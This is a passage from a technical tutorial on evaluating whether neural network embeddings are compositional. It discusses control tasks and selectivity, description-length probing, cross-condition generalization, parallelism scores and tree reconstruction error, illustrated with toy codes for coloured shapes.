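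A control task can only measure memorization if the test images come from combinations in the probe's training set, because the random label of a new combination can't be inferred. Some tasks in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) didn't meet this condition. They used short word sequences, and no sequence appeared in both the training and test sets. The control probes had a negative R² throughout, meaning that they did worse than predicting the average, so selectivity came out higher than the real probe's score. The paper also found that control scores changed very little while the language models trained, so for many tasks selectivity just followed the real score.

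The random labels should still let a probe use whatever shortcut the evaluator suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes on states from different positions in a language model's written reasoning. A probe might predict success just by recognizing a state's position, so one control gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat the second control, so they were detecting something besides position. Similarly, if red images in a data set were mostly squares, shuffling the colour labels among images of the same shape would measure how well shape alone predicts colour.

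The control probe's training time also matters. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) trained a nonlinear probe on parts of speech and a control probe on random tags for the same number of steps. Accuracy averaged 96% on parts of speech and 63% on random tags, and they took the 33-point difference, called selectivity, as a sign that the probe was not too expressive. The 63% is a fair measure of what the probe memorizes in that many steps, but random tags generally take longer to learn, so more steps would probably have raised it.

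### Does control accuracy measure the probe?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task, since random labels cannot be in the representation. *Probing via Prompting* challenges this. Li, Cotterell and Sachan learned a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the input, that made GPT-2 itself produce the label, instead of training a classifier on its embeddings. They compared this method with a linear probe and a probe with hidden layers, on the trained GPT-2 and on a version with random weights.

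| Network and task | Prefix | Hidden layers | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2, real tags | 94.28% | 94.01% | 89.56% |
| Trained GPT-2, random tags | 74.48% | 69.58% | 48.75% |
| Random GPT-2, real tags | 13.14% | 47.89% | 38.84% |
| Random GPT-2, random tags | 7.66% | 45.71% | 35.76% |

On the random network, the prefix barely beat the majority-class rate of 12.58%, which suggests that it learned the least by itself. But on the trained network its control accuracy was 74.48%, so its selectivity was the lowest of the three methods, at 19.80 points against 24.43 and 40.81. The two checks therefore ranked the methods in opposite orders. All three methods also did much worse on the random tags when the network had random weights, so control accuracy depends on the network as well as the method.

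The objection is correct, and the toy codes demonstrate it even more simply. The same linear probe with the same A/B labels can reach 100% on the conjunctive code but no more than 75% on the additive one. Hewitt and Liang also assume that some representations make words easier to identify when they explain the difference between ELMo's layers. The 74.48% figure matters less for ordinary linear probes, because a prefix changes the computation inside the network, while a probe only reads from a fixed embedding.

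Control accuracy depends on the representation, which makes it useful for testing a regularizer. With the probe held constant, a drop in control accuracy means that combinations of attributes have become harder to tell apart linearly, as they should if the embeddings are becoming additive. Suppose that colour accuracy is 95% in both networks, but control accuracy is 70% in the ordinary network and 40% in the regularized one. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, rises from 25 to 55 points even though colour is no easier to read. The embeddings may have become more additive, or the network may have lost some information about shape. A shape probe would help to decide between these explanations, so the evaluator should report its score and the others separately, rather than only the difference.

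*Cosine Misleads* applied control tasks to networks trained with auxiliary losses, which are extra training terms much like a regularizer. It tested five variants of a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. In all five, a probe for the correct answer had a selectivity above 25 points at one position in the sequence, but below 10 points at the position where the model feeds an internal vector back into its own input. The paper takes this as evidence that the fed-back vectors carried no structure specific to the answer.

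### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Selectivity depends on the probe's settings, and probes on many networks reach nearly 100% accuracy. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the embeddings, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the embeddings, her message can be short.

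In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any compression. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the total length is

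L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their embeddings)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1. Suppose that there are 1,000 images in four colours, sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. Without compression, each label costs 2 bits, or 2,000 in total. If the labels in the second block cost 0.5 bits each and those in the third 0.1, the total is 200 + 200 + 50 = 450 bits. A control task might reach the same 0.1 bits in the last block but cost 1.5 bits per label in the second, for a total of 850. The last probe is equally good in both cases, but the random labels took more data to learn.

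The other version charges for the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution π for the weights, and Alice sends a distribution β that allows more uncertainty for weights that need less precision. The length is

L = KL(β ‖ π) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | zᵢ)]

where KL(β ‖ π) is the cost in bits of moving from the prior to β, and the expectation is over weights drawn from β. This version needs a special kind of probe, whereas the online version only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

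Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's initial word embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the online description length was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302. On the next layer, the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. Across ten probe settings on the initial embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the description was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The version of the measure that includes the probe's weights in the description length also removes unneeded units. On the first layer above the word embeddings, it kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, against 272 and 260 for the random ones.

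The method also separated trained and random networks more clearly than accuracy did. For part-of-speech tagging on another data set, probe accuracy was 97.8% for a layer of the trained ELMo and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the word embeddings. The online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits, respectively.

Recent papers still use description length. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) used the online version to test how well models represent features of speech sounds. To compare languages, it divided the uncompressed length by the compressed one. In the example above, this ratio is 2,000/450, or about 4.4. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combined the measure with control tasks, reasoning that a selective probe should compress the real labels but not the random ones. *Excess Description Length of Learning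 Generalizable Predictors* (2026) adapted the idea to measure how much information a model absorbs from its training data.

A shorter description of colour shows that colour has become easier to learn from the embeddings, but the probe may still not have learned one rule for all shapes. The first hundred images will probably include all 16 combinations, after which the probe can treat each combination as a special case.

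### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned the whole preference for simple probes. If the aim is to find out how much an embedding R reveals about a property T, the natural measure is their mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. A probe's average cross-entropy can never be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The more accurate the probe's probabilities, the closer the bound, which means that the evaluator should use the best probe available, however complex. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task.

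The paper then proves that if a network gives different inputs different embeddings, the embedding contains exactly as much information about T as the raw input. Processing cannot add information about T that the input lacked, and none is lost because someone could in principle work out the input from the embedding. For the four objects, both codes therefore carry 1 bit about colour, as would four random vectors. No regularizer could raise this figure, and we could learn nothing from it about how the network arranges its embeddings.

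Pimentel and colleagues also criticized control tasks. The ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's task is a lookup table of words and their tags, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing. They questioned penalizing memorization, since word learning depends on it. With coloured shapes, there is a good reason to penalize it. Compositional structure is supposed to make memorizing each combination unnecessary, so an evaluator needs to know whether a probe could have succeeded by memorizing.

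Pimentel and colleagues measured how much more information BERT's embeddings contain than fastText's, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Using large probes tuned separately for each language, they found a gain for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In English it was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total uncertainty. The measured gain was negative in the other six languages (−0.13 bits in Turkish), although in theory it can't be negative. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning good probes from limited data. Their estimates were meant to measure only information, but also depended on how easily a probe could extract it.

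They accept that many researchers want to measure ease of extraction, and suggest that future work should define it properly. Description length is one way to do so. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that the preference for simple probes remains disputed, and describes another measure, V-information, which is how much a representation helps a stated family of predictors improve on a baseline. For linear probes, the additive code has 0 bits of V-information about the A/B grouping, because logistic regression can do no better than predict even odds. The conjunctive code has 1 bit, although the mutual information is 1 bit for both codes.

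*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) narrowed the dispute by arguing that Hewitt and Liang's method of controlling the labels is equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' method of controlling the representation if the control is random. By 2026, Barez and colleagues had combined several of these ideas. They advise researchers to report control tasks, use the least expressive probe that is justified, show the trend across layers as well as the best layer, and repeat the analysis with different seeds and data splits.

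### Readable factors and additive structure

If embeddings are additive, a linear probe can normally recover each factor. To read colour, the probe's weights can be at right angles to every difference between shapes, so that the score depends only on colour. This works as long as the differences between colours are not linear combinations of the differences between shapes. Suppose a single axis holds both factors, with red adding 1, blue −1, square 2 and circle −2. The red square is then at 3, the blue square at 1, the red circle at −1 and the blue circle at −3. The code is additive, but red and blue alternate along the axis, so no linear probe can separate them. A regularizer that gives each factor its own direction avoids this problem.

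Additive structure with separate directions requires colour to be linearly readable, so a clear failure of the linear probe is strong evidence against that structure. The usual advice, found for example in *Representation in large language models* (2025), is that a probe's failure is poor evidence that information is absent, but this advice concerns information in any form, including forms a linear probe can't read.

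The probe could also fail because there are too few images or α is too large, so these causes need to be ruled out. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that control tasks can check a positive result, but a negative one needs an analysis of statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. An easy check is to add a small fixed vector to a random half of the embeddings and see whether a new probe can tell which embeddings were changed.

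Success is much weaker evidence, because a probe might rely on something that correlates with the factor, or colour might have been easy to read from the start. Averaging an image's red and blue pixel values is a linear operation, so a linear probe on the raw pixels could do well without any network. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on test questions, similarly requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences alone, in addition to a control with random labels.

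Even if probes were much more accurate on the regularized network than on the raw pixels and the unregularized network, that would not show that its embeddings are additive. If a network assigned each of the 16 combinations a random vector in 1,000 dimensions, linear probes could predict both colour and shape perfectly, even though the embeddings of red squares and red circles would be unrelated.

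## Testing probes on combinations they have not seen

Probes can succeed on random vectors like these because they are trained on every combination. A stronger test is to train the colour probe on some combinations and score it on others. A probe trained to tell red from blue on stars can identify a triangle as red only if the network represents red similarly for both shapes. Success would support part of the second claim about a regularizer, that the network uses the same parts in every combination.

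### Withheld from the probe, or from the network too

The evaluator can withhold a combination from the probe's training data only, or from the network's training data as well. People often confuse these two tests.

| | Probe trained on the combination | Probe not trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Network trained on it** | Colour is readable (the ordinary test) | Familiar combinations share a direction for colour |
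| **Network not trained on it** | Colour is still readable in new combinations | The network places new combinations where the familiar ones predict |

If a combination is left out of only the probe's training data, the network may still have adjusted that combination's embedding during its own training. A good probe score then shows that the familiar embeddings form a regular pattern, but not that a new one would fit into it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses this distinction to reconcile its consistent evidence of compositional representations in neural networks with a long line of earlier work that found networks handle new combinations badly. Perhaps networks build compositional representations only for the combinations in their training data. The paper gives the example of word2vec, a 2013 model that stores one vector for each word in its vocabulary.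 The stored vectors can be very regular, but a word outside the vocabulary has no vector. Whether something similar happens in networks that are not lookup tables remains an open question.

Withholding combinations from the network is usually much harder on it. When *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controlled which combinations image models saw in training, accuracy dropped by 27–95% on the unseen ones, though training on more of the combinations helped. The paper also shows that if the embeddings have a linear structure, two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalization. (In pretrained vision models, as Uselis and colleagues found, more additive embeddings go with better accuracy on unseen combinations.)

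With the 4 × 4 grid of colours and shapes, the evaluator can run both tests on the same network, which was trained on eight combinations, two of each colour. For the harder test, the evaluator fits a four-way colour probe on those eight and scores it on the four test combinations, where chance accuracy is 25%. The easier test uses pairs of colours that share a shape in the training set. Red and blue both occur with stars, so the evaluator trains a red-or-blue probe only on stars and scores it on the red triangle and the blue square, where chance accuracy is 50%. Blue and green share the square, green and yellow the circle, and yellow and red the triangle, so there are four such probes.

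If a network passes the easier test but fails the harder one, it arranges familiar combinations consistently but puts new ones in the wrong place. It then helps to fit another probe with the test combinations included in its training data. If this probe can read colour, the network still encodes colour for the new combinations, but along a different direction.

### Leaving out one object at a time

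The two codes for four objects give opposite results on this kind of test. Suppose we leave out each object in turn and fit a maximum-margin probe to the other three. This probe is the linear classifier with the widest possible gap between its two classes. It gives an embedding z the score w · z + b, where b is the bias, and classifies the object as red if the score is positive.

In the additive code, holding out the red square leaves a red circle at (1, −1) and two blue objects at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The widest gap between the colors is from x = −1 to x = 1, so w = (1, 0) and b = 0. The red square at (1, 1) gets a score of 1, which is positive, so the probe correctly labels it red. By symmetry, the probe is also correct when each of the other three objects is held out, for a total of 4 out of 4.

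In the conjunctive code, the three remaining objects lie on the second, third and fourth axes. The maximum-margin probe has

w = (0, 4/3, −2/3, −2/3) and b = −1/3

which gives the red circle a score of 1 and both blue objects a score of −1. The red square is (1, 0, 0, 0). No training object has anything on the first axis, so that axis carries no weight and only the bias is left. The score is −1/3 and the answer is "blue". The conjunctive code scores 0 of 4.

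A probe with no information about the missing object should get about half the answers right. The score of zero comes from the way the data is split. Taking out a red object leaves one red and two blue, which shifts the probe's bias towards blue exactly when the right answer is red. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) describes the same fault in a standard procedure that tests a model on each data point after training it on all the others. Removing a point moves the average of the remaining labels away from that point's own label. A rule that uses only this average and predicts the opposite therefore ranks every held-out point correctly. Ordinary models tend to predict towards the average instead. On random data, logistic regression scored 0.23 on average on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 (the chance that a random positive example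 ranks above a random negative one). Random forests and nearest-neighbour models follow the average less closely, and both scored 0.48.

Austin and colleagues propose also removing a random training point with the opposite label, so that the balance of labels never changes. With coloured shapes, it matters which point we remove. If we hold out both squares, the probe trains on a red circle and a blue circle, which differ only in colour. But if we hold out the red square and the blue circle, the probe trains on a red circle and a blue square, and the labels match colour and shape equally well. Even with the additive code, both held-out objects then get a score of 0, a tie that counts as 50%.

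| Objects held out | Additive code | Conjunctive code |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 100% | 0% |
| A red and a blue of the same shape | 100% | 50% |
| A red and a blue of different shapes | 50% | 50% |

The maximum-margin boundary depends on where the points lie, not on how many there are, so adding more images of the red circle would not fix the first row. The evaluator has to balance the set of combinations rather than the number of images of each.

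### Cross-condition generalization performance

Neuroscientists have a standard version of this test. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call each combination a condition and define the cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) of a factor with two values as

CCGP = (1/|S|) Σₛ (accuracy on the conditions held out in split s)

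where S is the set of splits. Each split holds out the same number of conditions for both values of the factor, and the probe trains on the rest. With eight conditions, four for each value, holding out one on each side gives 4 × 4 = 16 splits. If the eight conditions form the corners of a cube, a maximum-margin probe gets all 16 right, so the confusion between colour and shape in the third row above does not arise.

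The eight conditions came from a task in which monkeys saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. The correct responses and rewards changed together, without warning, between two contexts. Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. Shortly after an image appeared, an ordinary linear probe on one prefrontal area decoded the context with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP was at chance. In the other prefrontal area, in a window that ended just after the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was also about 90% but CCGP was about 80%, so ordinary accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two cases.

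CCGP for context was also lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.07 to 0.11 depending on the area. Ordinary accuracy fell by not much less, 0.05 to 0.07, but its estimates were about three times as noisy and the change was not significant. The difference in significance is therefore only weak evidence that mistakes are more closely associated with lower CCGP than with lower ordinary accuracy.

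A simulation in the same paper is closer to the evaluator's problem. A small network learned to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. Eight digits can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and a linear probe on the last hidden layer decoded all 35 almost perfectly. Only the two groupings the network had to report had a CCGP above chance.

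One way to estimate chance performance is to shuffle the labels of individual images, which makes all the conditions look alike and keeps CCGP close to 50%. Another is to put each condition at a random location, which keeps the conditions distinct. With so few conditions, a probe can then score well above or below 50% by luck. Bernardi and colleagues use whichever method gives the wider range of chance scores.

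The evaluator should report CCGP for every factor, because a network that ignores shape and puts all red objects at one point and all blue objects at another will have perfect CCGP for colour. They should also report ordinary accuracy, because CCGP can change when ordinary accuracy does not. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026), ordinary accuracy for shape stayed the same as the animals learned, but the accuracy of probes trained on one set of stimuli and tested on another increased. A successful regularizer could easily produce the same pattern.

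### Below chance on balanced splits

Scores can fall below chance even when the splits are balanced. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave language models a text version of the monkeys' task. The task used four made-up words instead of images and had two hidden contexts with opposite correct answers. CCGP for context averaged 0.29 in the lower layers, although every split held out one condition from each context.

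A likely reason is that these layers mainly represent which word is present. Each word occurs once in each context, so a held-out condition lies close to the same word in the other context, which the probe has learned with the opposite label. If the layers encoded only the word, the probe would score 12.5%. In 12 of the 16 splits, the two held-out conditions involve different words, and the probe would get both wrong. In the other four, they involve the same word, which the probe has never seen, so the result would be a tie, counted as half correct.

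A factor's direction can also reverse between conditions. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026), a probe learned to tell left from right on the screen from neural activity for a person's own position. It scored 0.73 when applied to the prey the person had chosen to chase, but only 0.32 for the other prey. The paper interprets the low score as an inverted axis because it was far from the scores that shuffled labels produced. In an extreme case from the additive toy code, a probe for the A/B grouping (red square and blue circle against the other two) that is trained on squares gets both circles wrong. A score well below chance on balanced splits is therefore evidence of structure, but not of the structure the regularizer was meant to create.

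### The parallelism score

The same paper by Bernardi and colleagues introduced a measure that doesn't need a probe. It checks whether the step from blue to red points the same way for every shape. For the four objects,

PS = cos( f(red square) − f(blue square), f(red circle) − f(blue circle) )

In the additive code, both steps are (2, 0), so the parallelism score is 1. In the conjunctive code, the steps are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). These are at right angles, so the score is 0.

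With n conditions on each side, we match each condition on one side with one on the other, and let v₁, …, vₙ be the steps between the matched conditions, scaled to length 1. The score is the mean cosine over all pairs of steps, for the best matching:

PS = max over matchings of [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σᵢ﹤ⱼ vᵢ · vⱼ

Bernardi and colleagues took the maximum because they did not want to assume which conditions belong together. Choosing the best of 24 matchings raises the score even for random data, so any baseline must also use the best matching. An evaluator who knows the factors can match conditions by shape instead. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also used known pairs of concepts. It compared the offset from one concept to the other across conditions, then averaged over the pairs.

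Most real embeddings will fall between the two toy codes. To see how the measures change between them, we can give the additive code a third coordinate, equal to h for the red square and the blue circle and −h for the other two objects. This is the additive code when h = 0, and at h = 1 all four objects are equally far apart, as in the conjunctive code. The parallelism score for colour is (1 − h²)/(1 + h²). Suppose that the images of each object scatter around its point with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, and that the probe has plenty of images to learn from.

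| h | Parallelism score | Colour accuracy, all objects in training | Colour accuracy, trained on squares and tested on circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 98% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 98% | 61% |
| 1 | 0 | 98% | 50% |

Ordinary accuracy stays the same throughout. Accuracy on the held-out shape falls, but slowly at first, so 91% is compatible with a sizeable departure from additivity. Bernardi and colleagues found a similar partial departure in their recordings. Several factors had high CCGP, but linear probes could also read most of the other groupings more accurately than a perfectly factorized code would allow.

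As with control tasks, dividing the whole embedding by a single number is safer than standardizing each coordinate, which could make a nearly additive code look conjunctive.

### Sixty-four tasks from twelve rules

*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) tested whether parallelism is associated with the ability to handle new combinations. The task combines a logic rule, a sensory rule and a motor rule, such as "both", "red" and "left index". The sensory rule picks out a feature of two successive stimuli, the logic rule sets a condition on it, and the motor rule determines which finger to use. Four rules of each kind give 64 combinations, called contexts. People who had practised four contexts were 87.67% accurate on those four and 84.17% on the other 60.

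The paper extends the parallelism score to factors with more than two values. For each pair of rules, such as "both" and "either", it takes the 16 pairs of contexts that differ only in that rule and compares the directions of the 16 steps between them, then averages over all pairs of rules of the same kind. The same method gives a colour score for the 4 × 4 grid, with six pairs of colours and four steps for each. To get a baseline for their brain scans, Ito and colleagues shuffled the labels within each kind of rule 1,000 times and recalculated the score each time, correcting for the number of brain regions. The regions that passed had average scores of only 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logic rules and 0.29 for motor rules, so a score can be far above chance and still far from 1.

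The artificial networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. Some received no pretraining, while others first learned tasks with a single rule ("primitives"), tasks that combined two rules, or both. Ito and colleagues then tested them on the full three-rule task without any training on it, so all 64 combinations were new. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Pretraining | Accuracy on the 64 contexts | Parallelism score |
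|---|---|---|
| None | 23.25% | Lowest |
| Single rules | 31.51% | Higher than with none |
| Pairs of rules | 70.57% | Higher than with single rules |
| Both | 92.15% | Higher than with none, no significant gain over pairs |

During the combined pretraining, parallelism and accuracy on the full task rose together, with a correlation of 0.88. Ito and colleagues conclude that the abstract representations directly facilitated generalization, but the correlation alone can't establish that, because almost any two quantities that improve with training will correlate. The last two rows of the table are better evidence, because they show accuracy rising by more than 21 points without a significant increase in parallelism. Something else must have improved as well, possibly the later layers' use of the representation.

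These networks also receive each rule on its own input unit, so even untrained ones may show some parallelism. When measuring parallelism, Ito and colleagues added noise to the inputs to make the features less orthogonal. This lowered all the scores, so their absolute values can't be compared with those from other studies.

### When the penalty is the parallelism score

If a regularizer directly rewards parallel steps, a higher parallelism score only shows that training worked. Zeng and Wang switched off the usual language-modelling loss and trained language models with such a penalty, computed from the hidden context, the response and the outcome. The share of sessions in which a model could infer a change of context from a single error rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. When the penalty acted on the higher layers, the parallelism score in those layers reached about 0.87. CCGP, which the penalty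 did not target directly, changed less. In the middle and higher layers, it was about 0.56–0.60 when the penalty acted only on the lower layers and 0.66–0.67 when it acted on the middle ones.

Comparing penalties at different depths partly controls for extra exposure to the task, because the training sequences and labels were the same at every depth. A penalty on the higher layers improved accuracy after the first error by about 21 percentage points, while one on the lower layers improved it by only about 5, which was not significant after correction. Extra exposure therefore can't explain the whole effect. The comparison doesn't show whether the true labels mattered, which a sham penalty on the higher layers would test.

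Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of task, with no geometric penalty, raised the share of successful sessions to 76.1% and the parallelism score from 0.481 to 0.638. It did better than the penalty, which an evaluator would miss by comparing the penalty only with the original model.

### Noise, weak signals and correlated factors

The parallelism score depends on the mean embedding of each combination, and errors in those means make parallel steps look less parallel. Suppose that the true step from blue to red has length d and is identical for all shapes, and that each of D coordinates varies between images with variance σ². If every mean comes from n images, the measured cosine will be about

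d² / (d² + 2Dσ²/n)

With d = 2, D = 1,000 and σ = 0.2, the measured score is 0.5 for 20 images per combination and 0.91 for 200, although the true score is 1. A regularizer that reduced the variation between images would therefore raise the measured score without changing the directions of the steps, even if every network were tested with the same number of images. A better check is to split the images into halves and measure each step once in each half. The cosine between the two measurements of the same step shows how high the score could be with that much noise. The evaluator can then divide the cosine between the steps for different shapes, also measured across halves, by this maximum.

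The parallelism score ignores the length of the steps, so it can be 1 even when the factor is barely decodable. Bernardi and colleagues warn of a case where the test conditions are much closer together than the training conditions. For example, let red and blue squares be at x = 1 and x = −1, and red and blue circles at x = 0.1 and x = −0.1. The steps from red to blue are parallel. But if the points scatter around these positions with a standard deviation of 0.5, a colour probe trained on squares is right on 98% of squares and only 58% of circles. Ito and colleagues guarded against weak signals by checking that a standard probe could also decode the rules from the regions with significant parallelism.

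Even long, parallel steps do not guarantee a good score on held-out combinations if the directions for two factors are not at right angles. For example, a code could place the blue circle at (−1, 0), the red circle at (1, 0), the blue square at (2, 1) and the red square at (4, 1). This code is perfectly additive, and both colour and shape have a parallelism score of 1. But a colour probe trained on circles has its boundary at x = 0 and classifies both squares as red, because changing the shape moves an object further along the colour axis than changing the colour does. So a failure on held-out combinations does not rule out additive structure, since it may only mean that the factors' directions are not at right angles.

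Correlated factors in the data can cause this kind of overlap. If most of the red objects in training are squares, a network can use squareness as a sign of red, and may represent the two in similar directions. A color probe trained mostly on red squares and blue circles will also put some of its weight on shape, and then do worst on the red circles and blue squares used in the test. The evaluator can prevent this problem in the probe by training it on equal numbers of images from a balanced set of combinations, even if the network's training data were skewed.

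A correlation that holds in every combination is harder to detect. If red objects are always slightly larger than blue ones, a network that represents only size could have a high CCGP and a parallelism score of 1 for "colour". Holding out combinations would not reveal this, because the held-out red objects would also be larger.

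## Measuring how well the parts add up

A colour probe tests one factor at a time, and the parallelism score ignores how long the steps are. A more direct way to check whether a network reuses its parts is to find the best vector for each part, rebuild every embedding from those vectors, and measure how far the rebuilt embeddings are from the real ones. This gives one number for the whole grid, but the number depends on several choices, some of which can make even the conjunctive code look perfectly additive.

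### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas calls the remaining distance the tree reconstruction error (TRE). The "tree" is a description of how each input is built from its parts, which the evaluator has to know beforehand. For a red square it is just the pair (red, square). Descriptions can also be nested, so a scene with two objects might be ((red, square), (blue, circle)). The calculation has four steps:

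1. Choose a distance δ between embeddings, such as the length of their difference.
2. Choose a composition function ∗, such as addition.
3. Give every part a vector η, and adjust all these vectors together, usually by gradient descent, until the composed embeddings are as close as possible to the real ones.
4. Record the distance that remains for each input, and average over the inputs.

For N coloured shapes, the result is

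TRE = (1/N) Σₓ δ( f(x), η(colour of x) ∗ η(shape of x) )

For the additive code, the vectors (1, 0) for red, (−1, 0) for blue, (0, 1) for square and (0, −1) for circle add up to the exact embedding of every object, so the TRE is 0. For the conjunctive code, the best sum for the red square is (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25), which is 0.5 away from the true embedding (1, 0, 0, 0). The error is the same for the other three objects, so the TRE is 0.5. Andreas proves that the error is zero for every input exactly when the network satisfies his equation f(x) = f(a) ∗ f(b).

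With ordinary distance, halving every embedding also halves the TRE, so a regularizer that only shrinks the embeddings would appear to work. In his experiments on images and words, Andreas used cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. But adding the same vector to every embedding can lower the cosine distance. The fit above for the conjunctive code has a cosine distance of 0.13. If we add (5, 5, 5, 5) to all four embeddings and to the fit, they all point in nearly the same direction and the distance drops to about 0.001, although the objects are arranged exactly as before. Subtracting the mean embedding first avoids this.

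The errors for individual inputs are often informative too. Andreas trained vectors for English words and two-word phrases, then measured how well a sum of word vectors could reproduce each phrase's vector. The errors were smallest for phrases such as "application form" and "polo shirt", and largest for phrases such as "lip service" and "nest egg", whose meanings don't follow from their words. The errors correlated only weakly with people's ratings of how compositional each phrase was (−0.34). On a grid of coloured shapes, one large error for the yellow star could reveal an exception that the average hides.

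The evaluator has to restrict ∗ in advance. Andreas proved that an unrestricted ∗ can be a table that lists the right embedding for every pair of parts, which makes the TRE 0 for any embeddings, even random ones. Fitting ∗ on some combinations and testing it on others would detect such a table, because it has no entry for pairs it was not built from.

### Low errors from codes that say little

Even with a restricted ∗, an embedding that contains almost no information can have a low TRE. Andreas found many cases of this when he trained 100 pairs of networks to play a communication game. In each pair, a speaker saw two objects with two attributes each and sent a four-symbol message, from which a listener had to work out the attributes. A third of the possible object pairs never appeared in training.

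Addition would not have worked as ∗ here, because a green square with a blue triangle has the same parts as a green triangle with a blue square. Andreas used

θ ∗ θ′ = Aθ + Bθ′

where A and B are learned matrices that stay the same for all messages. Applying this rule first within each object and then across the two objects gives the two scenes different predictions. The difference between them is (A − B)B(η(square) − η(triangle)), which disappears if A and B are equal.

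Pairs of networks with a lower TRE tended to have a smaller gap between their rewards on familiar and new scenes (r = 0.50), as we would expect if compositional messages help with new combinations. But these pairs also tended to earn less reward overall (r = 0.57). Andreas attributes this largely to trivial strategies, such as a speaker that always sends the same message. That speaker has a TRE of 0, because every part can have the constant message as its vector if A and B add up to the identity matrix. The gap is also close to 0, because the listener does about as badly on familiar scenes as on new ones.

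Both correlations remained, at 0.60 and 0.38, among the pairs that earned more than half of the possible reward on new scenes, so trivial strategies don't fully explain them. But a low TRE was not necessary for good results. Two of the languages had TREs of 4.30 and 2.96 but led to almost the same reward on new scenes (0.61 and 0.59).

The same problem can occur early in training. In an experiment with images of coloured digits, TRE started low, rose, and then fell again. It started low because the network's representations did not yet distinguish the inputs much. If a penalty slows training, the regularized network could have a lower TRE just because it has learned less. Comparing networks at the same task loss reduces this risk.

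Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019), in *Locality and Compositionality in Zero-Shot Learning*, proposed a correction for embeddings that are easy to decompose into almost any parts. They compared several kinds of image encoder on animals, birds and scenes that people had labelled with attributes, such as wing colour. Variational autoencoders, for example, push their embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution, which can make them more decomposable whatever the attributes are. The correction is to calculate

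TRE ratio = TRE with the real attributes / TRE with random attributes

A ratio near 1 means that the real attributes are no better as parts than arbitrary ones. In the toy codes, swapping the labels of the two red objects raises the additive code's error from 0 to 1, so its ratio is 0. The conjunctive code's error stays at 0.5, so its ratio is 1. Shrinking the embeddings scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the ratio doesn't change. For a constant code the ratio is 0/0, so the evaluator can at least see that something is wrong. The random attributes should match the real ones in number and frequency, because a larger set of parts can fit almost any embeddings better.

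### Additive R² and its chance level

If ∗ is addition and the distance is squared, gradient descent is unnecessary. On a complete grid, we can find the best part vectors by averaging, as Trager and colleagues showed. We subtract the mean embedding f̄ from every embedding, then take the average of all the red objects as u(red), the average of all the squares as u(square), and so on. The share of the variation that these vectors explain is

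R² = 1 − Σₓ ‖f(x) − f̄ − u(colour of x) − u(shape of x)‖² / Σₓ ‖f(x) − f̄‖²

Averaging only works if every combination occurs equally often. If most of the red objects were squares, for example, the average for red would include some of the vector for square. Uselis and colleagues had this problem with pictures labelled with an adjective and a noun. Many pairs never occurred, so they found the part vectors by least squares instead. If there are several images of each combination, it is best to average those first, because no vector for red or for square can explain the difference between two images of red squares.

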